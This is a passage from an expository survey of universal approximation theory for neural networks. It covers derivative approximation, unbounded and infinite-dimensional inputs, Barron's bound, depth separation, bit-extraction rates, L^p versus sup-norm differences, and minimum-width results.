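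Allan Pinkus's survey *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999) also drops the boundedness assumption. In the version that Hutter presents, σ needs only to have m continuous derivatives and not be a polynomial. The proof again reduces the problem to polynomials in one variable. Networks with activation σ^(m) approximate the m-th derivative of such a polynomial uniformly, and integrating m times gives networks with activation σ that approximate the polynomial and its lower derivatives. On a bounded interval, integration multiplies the error by at most a fixed factor. The constants of integration add a polynomial of degree below m, which difference quotients of σ can approximate.

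The softplus network g illustrates the result. Its slope is 40 tanh(0.05x), which stays within 0.002 of the correct slope 2x on [−1,1].

Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, states the derivative theorem for any bounded, nonconstant, continuous activation, but omits the smoothness condition that the theorem needs. With a ramp activation that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere, every network is piecewise linear, and the only differentiable ones are affine. ReLU networks can match slopes except at their corners, but they can't approximate second derivatives in general because their own are zero wherever they exist. For the target x², whose second derivative is 2, this gives an error of 2.

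In *Neural network representation and learning of mappings and their derivatives*, White, Hornik and colleagues list robotics, control and sensitivity analysis among the applications of learning a function together with its derivatives, and describe a network that did this for a chaotic map. A more recent application is to generative diffusion models, which rely on the score, the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density. According to *Simultaneous Approximation of the Score Function* (2025), analysis of these models often involves approximating functions and their derivatives together from noisy data, a problem that remains underexplored. The related task of locating the ridges along which a density is concentrated requires the score and its derivatives up to order three.

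### Far from the origin

A theorem about every compact set does not provide one network for the whole space. It provides one network for [−10,10] and perhaps a different one for [−100,100], with no bound on the error of either outside its own interval. The softplus network g, built to approximate x² on [−1,1], behaves as follows further out:

| x | Target x² | Network g(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
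| 1 | 1 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 100 | 96.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,446 | 6,554 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 39,445 | 960,555 |

For large x the network is nearly a straight line of slope 40, while the target keeps getting steeper. Fitting the network on a longer interval only delays the failure. The error can be worse for other targets and activations. Van Nuland notes that theorems of this kind allow errors that grow exponentially with the size of the input, or faster.

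*Approximation capabilities of neural networks on unbounded domains* (Wang and Qu, 2019) proves that networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid, ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU or softplus units cannot approximate nonzero L^p functions over the whole space R^n when n ≥ 2. If at least two input coordinates are unbounded, the only function with a finite L^p norm that such a network can represent is zero.

A single neuron is a ridge function, constant along each hyperplane w·x = c. If it is nonzero on one of these hyperplanes, it does not decay along it, so its L^p norm over the whole space is infinite. Neurons cannot cancel one another's ridges. For sigmoid units in the plane, the proof groups together units with parallel weight vectors. Each group is a ridge function r(u·x), where u is the common direction. Far out along a strip on which u·x stays bounded, every other group approaches a constant, so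 the network approaches r(u·x) plus a constant. If the network's L^p norm is finite, this limit must be zero, so r is constant. The same holds for every group, so the whole network is constant, and it must be zero because no other constant has a finite L^p norm on the plane. For ReLU units, the argument works with "affine" in place of "constant".

The obstacle disappears when only one coordinate is unbounded. A ridge that is not parallel to the strip R × [0,1] crosses it and leaves, so a bump-shaped ridge has a finite integral over the strip. For p of at least 2, Wang and Qu prove that if networks with one input are dense in L^p(R), then networks with n + 1 inputs are dense in L^p(R × [0,1]^n). They show that this covers ReLU, softplus and monotone sigmoid units, among others. Their proof works directly in L^p, without going through a uniform approximation theorem. They left open the case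 of wedges of the plane with an angle below 180 degrees, such as the positive quadrant.

A second hidden layer also removes the obstacle. With σ the ReLU, the network

σ(1 − σ(x) − σ(−x) − σ(y) − σ(−y)) = max(0, 1 − |x| − |y|)

is a pyramid of height 1 that is zero outside a small diamond. The four inner neurons extend to infinity, but the outer one cuts them off. Narrow shifted copies of the pyramid can approximate every function in L^p on the plane, and Wang and Qu prove that two hidden layers of ReLU units are enough for any number of inputs. The earlier theorem that they cite for L^p used up to log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, which is 7 for 100 inputs. On a compact set the second layer adds nothing to density, since one layer is already universal.

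### Uniform approximation on the whole space

One hidden layer does better in the sup norm. Van Nuland proves that one-hidden-layer networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on R^n that tends to zero at infinity, provided the activation function σ is continuous and nonlinear and approaches a straight line at each end, as sigmoids and the ReLU do. With two or more inputs, however, no one-hidden-layer network tends to zero at infinity unless it is zero everywhere.

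The sequence of networks on the plane mentioned earlier, which converges uniformly although every network has an infinite L^p norm, comes from averaging ridges over all directions. Let r be a bump that is zero outside [−a, a], and consider the average of r(x cos θ + y sin θ) over θ. All the ridges overlap at the origin. At distance R from the origin, the fraction of directions that contribute is proportional to a/R, so the average decays like 1/R. A network uses only finitely many directions, say N, and each of its ridges still extends to infinity. But the height of each ridge is proportional to 1/N, so with enough directions the error is small everywhere. Networks on the plane can therefore be universal in the sup norm for functions that vanish at infinity, even though no nonzero network is in L^p.

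For bounded activations with limits at −∞ and +∞, van Nuland determines exactly which functions networks can approximate uniformly on R^n. If the two limits are equal, as for a bell-shaped activation, this set of functions is the same at every depth. It consists of the uniform limits of sums of terms g(Px), where P is a linear map to R^k for some k and g is a continuous function on R^k that vanishes at infinity. Each term can therefore be constant in some directions but must decay in the others.

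If the limits differ, as for a sigmoid, the approximable functions are the uniform limits of linear combinations of products tanh(a₁·x) × … × tanh(a_m·x). Two hidden layers are enough to approximate all of these functions, and more layers do not enlarge the set. With two or more inputs, one hidden layer is not enough. An example is a smoothed logical AND, which is close to 1 far out in the quadrant where x and y are both positive and close to 0 far out in the other three. Two hidden layers of sigmoids can represent such a function. In a network with one hidden layer, a sigmoid that approaches its upper limit in one direction approaches its lower limit in the opposite direction, so the network's limits in opposite directions add up to the same number for almost every pair. For AND, this sum is about 1 when one direction lies in the positive quadrant and about 0 when the directions lie in the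 two mixed quadrants. The network's errors in these four directions must therefore total at least about 1, so at least one of them is about 1/4 or more. Multiplying the function by a constant multiplies this error bound by the same constant, so a two-layer network can be at least any chosen distance from every one-layer network. On a bounded square, one layer can still approximate AND as closely as desired.

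### Weighted norms

Another way to handle unbounded inputs is to allow larger errors at larger inputs. Ariel Neufeld and Philipp Schmocker's *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function* divides the error at x by (1 + |x|)^γ before taking the largest value. With γ = 3, the network g has a weighted error below 0.008 on the whole line, even though its unweighted error at x = 1,000 is nearly a million.

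The density theorem covers every continuous non-polynomial σ that grows more slowly than |t|^γ, so the ReLU requires γ > 1. The target functions must also be continuous and grow more slowly than |x|^γ. With enough smoothness, the theorem extends to approximating derivatives.

The L^p result follows from the weighted uniform norm through the inequality

L^p(μ) norm of e ≤ weighted sup norm of e × (∫ (1 + |x|)^(γp) dμ(x))^(1/p).

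The last factor is finite when large inputs are rare enough under μ, as they are for a Gaussian distribution. It is infinite when μ is ordinary volume on all of R^n, so the theorem does not conflict with Wang and Qu's result.

### Inputs that are functions

In some applications the input is a function, such as a temperature curve or the initial state of a differential equation, and no finite list of numbers describes it completely. In *Density of Neural Network Classes on Compact Subsets of Topological Vector Spaces*, Baghbanbashi and Ghorbanalizadeh (2026) replace w·x in each neuron with a continuous linear functional, for instance a weighted integral of the curve. They assume that for any two different inputs, at least one of these functionals takes different values, and that the activation is a continuous squashing function.

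The proof first establishes uniform density on compact sets. As in Cybenko's proof, if the networks were not dense, some nonzero signed measure would integrate every neuron to zero. Any finite collection of functionals maps the inputs to a finite-dimensional space, where the classical theorem implies that the pushforward of this measure is zero. The original measure therefore integrates every polynomial in the functionals to zero, so it must be zero by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which is a contradiction. Density in L^p for probability measures supported on a compact set then follows by the two-step approximation that Leshno and colleagues used.

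Compactness is a severe restriction in infinite-dimensional normed spaces, where no ball is compact. A theorem about compact sets therefore does not cover even the set of all inputs of norm at most 1. Galimberti (2026), in *L^p Approximation Results for Infinite Dimensional Neural Networks*, avoids this restriction by proving the L^p theorem directly. The theorem holds for every Radon probability measure (one that compact sets can approximate from inside) on a Fréchet space, and every Banach space is a Fréchet space.

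In Galimberti's networks, the activation function maps the whole input space to itself. It must have a bounded range and behave like a sigmoid, approaching different fixed values on the two sides of a hyperplane as its argument is scaled up. It does not have to be continuous, because the proof only requires neurons to have finite L^p norms. Otherwise the proof follows Cybenko's, using half-spaces and a Fourier transform.

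Each of these neurons contains a linear operator on an infinite-dimensional space, so it can have infinitely many parameters. Galimberti shows that networks with finitely many parameters can approximate networks of these neurons if the input space is a Banach space with a Schauder basis, meaning that every element has a unique series expansion in that basis.

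## How large the network must be, 1993 to 2026

The density theorems allow a network any finite number of neurons. How many it needs depends on what we know about the target. Suppose we know only that the target on [0,1]^d has Lipschitz constant 1, where the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. To approximate it within 0.1 everywhere, we can cut the cube into cells of side 0.2 and use the target's value at the centre of each cell. Every point in a cell is within 0.1 of the centre, so the error is at most 0.1. This takes 5^d cells, which is 5 for one input variable, 3,125 for five and 9,765,625 for ten. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

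No method can avoid this exponential growth in the number of inputs, d, for this class of targets. Suppose each of the 5^d cells of side 0.2 contains a pyramid of height 0.1, pointing up or down and shrinking to zero at the cell's walls. Each choice of directions gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1. Two different choices differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cell, so no approximation can be within less than 0.1 of both. A method with error below 0.1 therefore needs a different approximation for each of the 2^(5^d) functions, which takes at least 5^d bits to specify. For ten inputs that is 1.2 megabytes. For an error below 0.01 it is 50^10 bits, or about 12 petabytes.

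This argument relies on counting bits, but a real-valued weight can in principle encode any number of them. Results about network size differ mainly in their assumptions about the target function and in how much information a single weight can encode.

### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, restricted the targets. Write f as a superposition of waves,

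f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω,

where the Fourier transform f̂(ω) gives the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector ω, and define

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

C is large when f contains strong high-frequency waves. Barron proved that if C is finite, then for every n and every probability distribution μ on the ball of radius r, some network with one hidden layer of n sigmoid neurons satisfies

∫ |f − g|² dμ ≤ (2rC)²/n.

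If rC = 5 and n = 10,000, the bound on the squared L^2 error is 100/10,000 = 0.01, so the L^2 error is at most 0.1. The number of inputs, d, does not appear in the bound. With d = 10, the network has (d + 2)n + 1 = 120,001 parameters.

The proof samples neurons at random. Taking real parts, with θ(ω) the phase of f̂(ω),

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω.

The bracket depends on x only through ω·x, which lies between −r|ω| and r|ω|, and its slope as a function of ω·x is at most 1. A step function with fine enough steps, built outwards from 0 in both directions, approximates it as closely as we like, and the absolute heights of the steps add up to at most 2r|ω|. Integrating over all frequencies with weight |f̂(ω)| gives a total height of at most 2rC. So we can approximate f − f(0) to any accuracy by an average of single steps of height ±2rC under some probability distribution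 over directions and thresholds.

If we draw n steps independently from that distribution and define g as f(0) plus their mean, then at every x the expected value of g(x) is f(x) and the variance is at most (2rC)²/n. The expected squared L^2 error is therefore at most (2rC)²/n, and at least one set of n steps has an error no larger than the expected one. The error of an opinion poll likewise depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the size of the population. Steep sigmoids can then replace the steps. Barron also uses a lemma of Lee Jones to show that one can choose the neurons one at a time without revising earlier ones, although finding each new neuron is still a difficult search.

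The bound depends on fitting the neurons to the target. If we fix n basis functions in advance and adjust only their coefficients, some target with the given C has an L^2 error on the unit cube of at least order (C/d) × n^(−1/d). To prove this, Barron takes 2n perpendicular cosine waves with L^2 norm 1 and frequencies no higher than about n^(1/d), and projects them onto the n-dimensional space that the basis spans. The squared norms of the projections add up to at most n, so at least one wave has at least half of its squared norm outside the space. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 1,024 times as many fixed basis functions, but only four times as many sigmoid neurons in Barron's bound.

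### Where the dimension hides

C can depend on the dimension d. For a ridge function, it is the same in every dimension. For the Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2), it is at most √d, but Barron warns that it grows exponentially with d for most other radial functions.

C can also be very large for products of one-variable functions. Let h(t) = (3/√8)(sin t + ⅓ sin 3t), which stays between −1 and 1, and let f(x) = h(x₁) × … × h(x_d). The amplitudes of the waves in h add up to √2, so those in f add up to 2^(d/2). Every frequency vector in f has length at least √d, so C is at least √d × 2^(d/2). For 100 inputs, C is at least about 10^16, which makes the bound useless, although a small network may still approximate f well on a given ball.

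If a function of d inputs has continuous partial derivatives up to order d/2 + 2, rounded down, then C is finite on any ball. For 100 inputs, that is order 52. Barron notes that classical expansions reach a similar rate on functions this smooth, but they need m^d terms. With 100 inputs, even m = 2 gives 2^100 terms, which is too many. The theorem avoids the curse of dimensionality by excluding most target functions, since in high dimensions C is small only for functions that are extremely smooth or have special structure.

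Within this class the rate is nearly the best possible. Barron reports that the squared error cannot fall faster than n^(−1−2/d) in the worst case. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* bounds the L^p error below by (LW)^(−1/2−1/d), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 inputs and a fixed number of layers, the exponent is −0.51, compared with −0.5 in Barron's theorem.

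### The price of accuracy everywhere

Barron's bound holds for every μ, even one concentrated at a single point, but the network may change with μ, so the bound does not guarantee a single network that is accurate at all inputs. Barron mentions sup-norm refinements, by himself and by Joseph Yukich, and random sampling gives a rough estimate of how much larger a network they require.

At a given x, the output of the sampled network depends on which of its steps are switched on. The steps that are on at x form a half-space in the space of directions and thresholds. By the theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, n random samples estimate the probabilities of all half-spaces at once, with an error of at most a constant times √(d/n). Some network therefore has a sup-norm error of at most

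K × rC × √(d/n),

where K is a constant that does not depend on f, d or n. So the number of neurons grows by a factor of order d. This is far cheaper than converting the L^2 bound with a Lipschitz constant.

### Weights that follow the target continuously

Approximation theorists more often assume that the target function has a fixed degree of smoothness, for example that all its partial derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in absolute value. For such targets, Hutter gives an upper bound of order n^(−s/d) on the error of a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, in every L^p norm and in the sup norm, if the activation is smooth and not a polynomial. One can fix the hidden neurons in advance, so that only the output weights depend on the target, and they depend on it linearly.

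In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli had proved that no method with W adjustable numbers beats the rate W^(−s/d) if those numbers depend continuously on the target. To see why, using the pyramids, suppose a method uses 5^d − 1 weights. Let f be the sum of the upright pyramids, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1, with at least one coefficient equal to 1 or −1. The possible lists of coefficients form the surface of a cube in 5^d dimensions, which is a deformed sphere of dimension 5^d − 1. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from this sphere to lists of 5^d − 1 numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points, so the method assigns the same network to some f and to −f. These differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cell, so the network is wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them. With ten inputs, a continuous method needs at least 9,765,625 weights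 to get the error below 0.1 for every f.

Hutter defends the continuity condition by arguing that gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, so a small improvement in the network should not require a jump to distant weights. However, *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017) cites a proof by Kainen and co-authors that, even with one hidden layer, the optimal weights do not in general depend continuously on the target function. The 1989 theorem also concerns the worst target in the class. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) points out that most functions of practical interest might still allow a continuous choice of weights at a faster rate.

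The gain from dropping continuity depends on the network, and with one hidden layer it is very small. Vitaly Maiorov proved in 1999 that for every activation function, some target has an L^2 error of at least order n^(−s/(d−1)). With ten inputs, the exponent can therefore rise only from s/10 to s/9, and a specially constructed sigmoid achieves this. Networks with complex weights behave similarly. For k derivatives and d complex inputs, equivalent to 2d real ones, *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks* (2023) improves the exponent from k/(2d) to k/(2d − 1) for some activations. It also proves that another, quite natural activation allows no gain beyond logarithmic factors.

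### A network of fixed size

Maiorov and Allan Pinkus showed in 1999 that a network with two hidden layers need not grow as the required accuracy increases. With a particular smooth, strictly increasing sigmoid, a fixed number of neurons is enough to approximate every continuous function on the cube uniformly to any accuracy. In Hutter's version, the hidden layers have (4d + 3)(2d + 1) and 4d + 3 neurons for d inputs, or 903 and 43 for ten inputs.

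The sigmoid contains a tilted copy of every one-variable polynomial with rational coefficients, each on its own stretch of the real line. A neuron's bias shifts the input to the stretch with the needed polynomial, and extra neurons undo the tilt. Kolmogorov's formula builds f from continuous functions of one variable, and polynomials approximate each of those.

This network stores the information about the target in the digits of its weights, so the number of weights is a poor measure of its size unless their precision is limited. With ten inputs, it has at most 48,849 weights and biases. Approximating every Lipschitz target with an error below 0.01 takes 50^10 bits, so the average weight must hold about 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes.

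### What depth adds

ReLU networks need no special activation to benefit from depth, and x² is the standard example. Let g be the tooth that rises from 0 to 1 on [0, ½] and falls back to 0 on [½, 1]. Three neurons compute it:

g(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½) + 2σ(x − 1).

Applying g to its own output produces two teeth, because the first tooth sweeps through [0,1] once on the way up and once on the way down. After s applications the result, g_s, is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, used these sawtooths to build

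f_m(x) = x − g_1(x)/4 − g_2(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m.

The function f_m agrees with x² at every multiple of 2^(−m) and is linear in between. The construction starts with the line x, which agrees with x² at 0 and 1. On an interval of length h, the chord of x² lies above the curve by h²/4 at the midpoint and by less elsewhere. Subtracting a triangular tooth of that height makes the function agree with x² at the midpoint too. The gap is the same on all intervals of equal length, so subtracting one multiple of a sawtooth corrects them all. After m rounds the intervals have length 2^(−m), so the sup-norm error is 2^(−2m−2).

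For m = 10 the error is about 2.4 × 10^(−7). The version in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) has at most five neurons in each layer, so about 50 neurons are enough. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of n neurons computes a function with at most n + 1 straight pieces, and the best linear approximation to x² on an interval of length h has a maximum error of h²/8. The shallow network therefore needs at least 724 neurons for the same accuracy. To divide the error by four, the deep network needs one more layer, while the shallow one needs double the width. Yarotsky proves more generally that a ReLU network with H hidden layers needs at least order ε^(−1/(2H)) neurons to approximate a smooth, non-affine function with error ε. These lower bounds are specific to ReLU networks, since three softplus neurons can approximate x² to any accuracy if their weights are large enough.

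Networks that can square can also multiply, because a product is a combination of squares, and so they can evaluate polynomials. Yarotsky lays a grid over the cube, takes a Taylor polynomial of the target at each grid point and blends the polynomials together. For targets with s derivatives, this gives a sup-norm error of ε with depth of order log(1/ε) and order ε^(−d/s) × log(1/ε) weights. Depth thus lets ReLU networks exploit smoothness about as well as networks with smooth activations do, but the curse of dimensionality remains because d is still in the exponent. Yarotsky also constructs a single target with s derivatives that needs at least order ε^(−d/(9s)) weights for arbitrarily small errors, even if the architecture may adapt to that target. The difficulty therefore does not come only from choosing a new worst-case target for each ε.

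### Storing many bits in one weight

The weights in Yarotsky's grid construction depend continuously on the target function, and its rate matches the 1989 limit up to a logarithmic factor. The first improvements on that limit were logarithmic and applied to Lipschitz functions of one variable. In *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2018) obtained a much larger improvement by letting depth grow in proportion to W, which reduces the sup-norm error for Lipschitz targets from order W^(−1/d) at fixed depth to order W^(−2/d).

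The construction first divides the cube into about W patches and interpolates the target between their corners, which leaves an error of order W^(−1/d). It then divides each patch into about W smaller cells. At this finer scale, the remaining error has only finitely many possible shapes, up to a small tolerance, and the digits of a single weight per patch encode which one occurs. For an input x, the network locates the patch and extracts the digits of its weight layer by layer until it reaches the cell that contains x. There are about W² cells in all, so the final error is of order (W²)^(−1/d).

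Up to constant factors, the grid of 9,765,625 cells now takes 3,125 patches, each with a weight of at least 3,125 bits. By comparison, a standard double-precision number has 53 significant bits.

Yarotsky also shows that no faster rate is possible. The VC dimension of a network architecture is the largest number of points that it can sort into two classes in every possible way as its weights vary. For a ReLU network with W weights and L layers, it is at most a constant times W × L × log W. A network that approximates all the pyramid functions with an error below the pyramids' height gets the sign right at the centre of every cell, so the number of cells cannot exceed the VC dimension. Since L is at most about W, there can be at most about W² log W cells. The same inequality shows that any rate faster than W^(−1/d) requires the depth to grow. According to *A general approximation lower bound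 in L^p norm*, threshold networks, whose neurons each output only one bit, gain at most logarithmic factors from depth.

*On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (Yang, 2024) gives the known sup-norm rate for ReLU networks of width w and depth L. For target functions of d variables with s derivatives, the error is of order (wL)^(−2s/d), up to logarithmic factors. At fixed depth, the number of weights W is about w², so the error is of order W^(−s/d). At fixed width, W is proportional to L, which gives W^(−2s/d).

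| Networks | Best error with W weights | Factor by which W must grow to halve the error (s = 1, d = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with weights continuous in the target | W^(−s/d) | 1,024 |
| One hidden layer, special activation | W^(−s/(d−1)) | 512 |
| ReLU, fixed depth | W^(−s/d) | 1,024 |
| ReLU, fixed width and growing depth | W^(−2s/d) | 32 |
| Two hidden layers, special activation | Any error with fixed W | 1 |

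### Targets that defeat shallow networks

These rates apply to whole classes of target functions, whereas depth separation theorems give particular functions that deep networks compute easily and shallower ones cannot approximate without far more neurons. Matus Telgarsky published the first such theorem for ReLU networks in 2015. As *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, a network with 2k layers of at most two neurons each solves a classification problem without error, while a shallow network with fewer than exponentially many neurons in k has a constant error rate.

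In Zhao's version of Telgarsky's 2016 theorem, for every sufficiently large L, a ReLU network with order L² layers and order L² neurons computes a function on [0,1] that differs by at least 1/32 in L^1 norm from the output of every ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L neurons. The function is a sawtooth with about 2^(L²+2) straight pieces. The shallower network has far fewer pieces, so some of them must span many teeth. Where such a piece stays below ½, it misses the upper half of every tooth, so the average error is at least 1/8. The same bound holds where it stays above ½, because it misses the lower halves. The theorem's constant is smaller because this bound can fail on teeth where a piece ends or crosses ½.

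On [0,1], a lower bound in L^1 is the strongest kind because it implies the same bound in every other L^p norm and in the sup norm. However, the target function is extremely steep. For L = 10 its slope is 2^102, about 5 × 10^30, so changing the sixteenth decimal of the input can change the output completely.

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir's *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) presents a function on R^d whose Lipschitz constant grows only polynomially with d. Networks with two hidden layers can approximate it with width polynomial in d, but networks with one hidden layer need width exponential in d. The theorem holds for general activation functions, with error measured in L^2 under a probability distribution constructed for the proof.

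The target depends only on the length of x, so two hidden layers suit it well. The first can compute x₁² + … + x_d² one coordinate at a time, and the second can apply a function to that sum. A network with one hidden layer is a sum of ridge functions, and the Fourier transform of a ridge function lies on a line through the origin. Weighting by the distribution thickens these lines into tubes, but a polynomial number of tubes is not enough because they cover only a tiny part of the directions over which a radial function spreads its high frequencies.

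### When an average is cheaper

A network with sup-norm error ε on the cube also has L^p error at most ε. An L^p guarantee might need fewer weights, because a network that is accurate on average can get the sign wrong in some cells, and the VC-dimension argument then fails.

Voigtlaender and Petersen (2019), in *Approximation in L^p(μ) with deep ReLU neural networks*, compared the results known at the time. For targets with smoothness s on the d-dimensional cube, an L^p error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/s) weights and a depth that does not grow as ε shrinks. They extended this result from Lebesgue measure to every finite measure μ on the cube. In the sup norm, the known construction for s above 1 was Yarotsky's, which has an extra logarithmic factor in the number of weights and a depth that grows as ε shrinks.

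The L^p and sup-norm cases differ because of errors near the boundaries between grid cells. A small ReLU network can switch a Taylor polynomial on inside a cell and off outside it, except in a thin strip along the boundary. These strips add little to the L^p error if they are thin enough and the grid avoids places where μ concentrates. In the sup norm, a large error at a single point is enough to break the bound, so the polynomials have to be blended using accurate multiplication. Whether fixed depth suffices for uniform approximation when s exceeds 1 was an open problem in 2019. The rate (wL)^(−2s/d) has since resolved it up to logarithmic factors, because it covers networks of fixed depth.

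*A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* showed that approximating smooth targets with ReLU networks is no easier in L^p, for any finite p, than in the sup norm, apart from logarithmic factors. This answered a question DeVore, Boris Hanin and Guergana Petrova raised in 2021.

The proof compares how many targets and how many networks can be far apart from one another. If networks approximate every target within ε, then any collection of targets pairwise more than 3ε apart gives equally many networks pairwise more than ε apart. There are many such smooth targets even when distance is measured in L^p. Among the up-and-down patterns on N cells, one can choose at least 2^(N/8) that differ pairwise in at least N/8 of the cells, so the corresponding functions differ substantially on average as well as at one point. A theorem of Shahar Mendelson bounds the number of networks that can be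 far apart in L^p in terms of a quantity closely related to the VC dimension. Together, these two counts give an L^p error of at least order (LW)^(−s/d), up to logarithms, which matches both ReLU rows of the table.

For monotone functions the two norms disagree completely. Take the function on the unit square that is 1 where x² + y² ≥ 1 and 0 elsewhere. It never decreases when x or y increases. A threshold network is constant on each of finitely many pieces with straight edges, and such pieces cannot fit a circular arc exactly. Some piece contains points from both sides, so the sup-norm error is at least ½ for every architecture. In L^p, two hidden layers of threshold neurons approximate every monotone function with values in [0,1], and the error is of order

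W^(−1/α), with α the larger of d and (d − 1)p,

apart from an extra logarithm when (d − 1)p = d. This rate is optimal for threshold networks up to logarithmic factors.

The exponent comes from the boundary along which the function jumps. Approximating this boundary to within distance 1/k takes about k^(d−1) small pieces. The error is then of order 1 on a set of volume about 1/k, so the L^p error is about k^(−1/p), or W^(−1/((d−1)p)) in terms of the number of weights W. With ten inputs, an error of 0.1 takes about 10^10 weights for p = 1 and 10^18 for p = 2, ignoring constants. The exponent tends to zero as p grows, which is consistent with the failure of approximation in the sup norm.

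Siegel (2022), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, determined where smooth targets stop behaving alike in the two norms. The targets have s derivatives with bounded L^q norm, so the derivatives may be large on small sets, and L^p measures the error, with p = ∞ standing for the sup norm. If

1/q − 1/p < s/d,

networks of width 25d + 31 and depth L achieve an error of order L^(−2s/d), and a matching lower bound holds up to logarithms. The width has to grow with d because networks that are too narrow are not universal at all. If the left-hand side is larger than s/d, the class contains functions with an infinite L^p norm, and no rate is possible.

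For ten inputs and targets whose first derivatives are square-integrable (s = 1, q = 2), the condition becomes p < 2.5. These targets have the full rate in L^2 but no rate in the sup norm, which would require more than five square-integrable derivatives. The exponent is the same for every p that meets the condition. Yang extended Siegel's theorem to networks that grow in both width w and depth L, with the rate (wL)^(−2s/d).

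The doubled exponent is unlikely to be useful in practice in either norm. Siegel notes that for these classes, any method storing its approximation in N bits has an error of at least order N^(−s/d). The faster rate therefore needs weights with ever more digits, which makes computing with them "inherently unstable". Voigtlaender and Petersen state that if each weight has only order log(1/ε) bits, a network of any depth needs order ε^(−d/s) weights, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an L^p error of ε.

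### Other measures of difficulty

Researchers have recently looked for classes of target functions that are easier to approximate than s/d suggests. One such class, the Korobov functions, has bounded mixed derivatives, which are taken in every coordinate at once. Barron had noted that classical expansions handle similar functions with order n(log n)^(d−1) terms instead of n^d. The logarithmic factor is still about 36 million for n = 1,000 and ten inputs. *Some Super-approximation Rates of ReLU Neural Networks for Korobov Functions* (2025) derives faster rates for this class than classical methods achieve with the same number of parameters.

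Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, measure how hard a function is to approximate by how hard it is to compute, instead of by its smoothness. Near zero, √x is as rough as a typical path of Brownian motion is everywhere, so both belong to the same Hölder class, for which the classical bound is order ε^(−2) neurons. But √x is easy to compute. To prove their theorem, they start from a circuit of elementary operations, such as addition, multiplication, division and maximum, that computes the target within ε, and replace each operation with a small network. The resulting network has error at most 2ε, and its size depends on the size of the circuit. For √x, they get order ε^(−1) neurons in the sup norm.

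Their main example is the map from the road lengths between k towns to the shortest distances. With 20 towns it has 190 inputs, and the grid of cells of side 0.2 would have 5^190 cells, about 10^133. The standard algorithm makes 20 rounds. In round r it replaces each distance D(i,j) with the smaller of D(i,j) and D(i,r) + D(r,j). Two ReLU neurons do this exactly, because

min(a, b) = σ(a) − σ(a − b) when a is not negative.

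A ReLU network with 20 hidden layers of 380 neurons, 7,600 in all, computes every shortest distance with no error in either the L^p or the sup norm. For general architectures, Kratsios and colleagues obtain networks with on the order of log(1/ε) nonzero parameters when k is fixed.

These bounds do not contradict the curse of dimensionality, which concerns the hardest function in a class. For Besov classes, a refinement of the Sobolev classes, Kratsios and colleagues recover the standard worst-case rates in L^p for finite p, and show that every architecture in a broad family achieves these rates if it contains at least one non-affine nonlinearity. They conclude that approximation power is a poor basis for choosing between architectures. Their smaller networks require a short computation of the target function, and someone who has only examples of the function's values usually does not know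 such a computation.

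## Narrow networks, where the two norms disagree, 2017 to 2026

The classical theorems fix the depth of a network and let its width grow. Since 2017 researchers have also studied networks with a fixed width and any number of layers, looking for the minimum width at which they are still universal. This minimum depends on the number of inputs dx, the number of outputs dy, the activation function and the norm. With unlimited width, by contrast, one hidden layer is enough in both norms on a compact set.

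Some lower bounds hold in either norm. If the width is below dx, the first weight matrix sends some direction to zero. The network is constant along that direction, so it cannot approximate |x|², the squared length of x. If the width is below dy, all outputs lie in an affine subspace with fewer than dy dimensions. *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (Cai, 2022) therefore gives max{dx, dy} as a lower bound for every activation function. With one input and one output, a network with a monotone activation needs width at least 2, because a width-1 network is monotone and cannot approximate x² on [−1,1].

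### Carrying the input along

A deep narrow network can imitate a wide one-hidden-layer network by computing its neurons one after another. In every layer, dx neurons hold a copy of the input and dy neurons hold the partial sums of the outputs. One more neuron computes the next σ(w·x + b), which the following layer adds to the sums. A ReLU neuron passes a stored value on unchanged if a bias first makes it positive. Other activations can do so approximately on a short interval where they are nearly linear with nonzero slope. The construction turns a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons into about 1,000 layers of width dx + dy + 1.

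In the first theorem of this kind, Zhou Lu and co-authors proved in 2017 that ReLU networks with one output can approximate in L^1 over all of R^dx if their width is dx + 4, but not if it is dx. The same year, Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke showed that the minimum width for uniform approximation on compact sets by ReLU networks lies between dx + 1 and dx + dy. In 2020 Patrick Kidger and Terry Lyons proved that width dx + dy + 1 is enough for every continuous non-polynomial activation that has a continuous, nonzero derivative at some point, and that width dx + dy + 2 is enough for non-affine polynomials. Polynomial activations work here because extra layers raise the network's degree without limit, whereas at fixed depth the degree is bounded.

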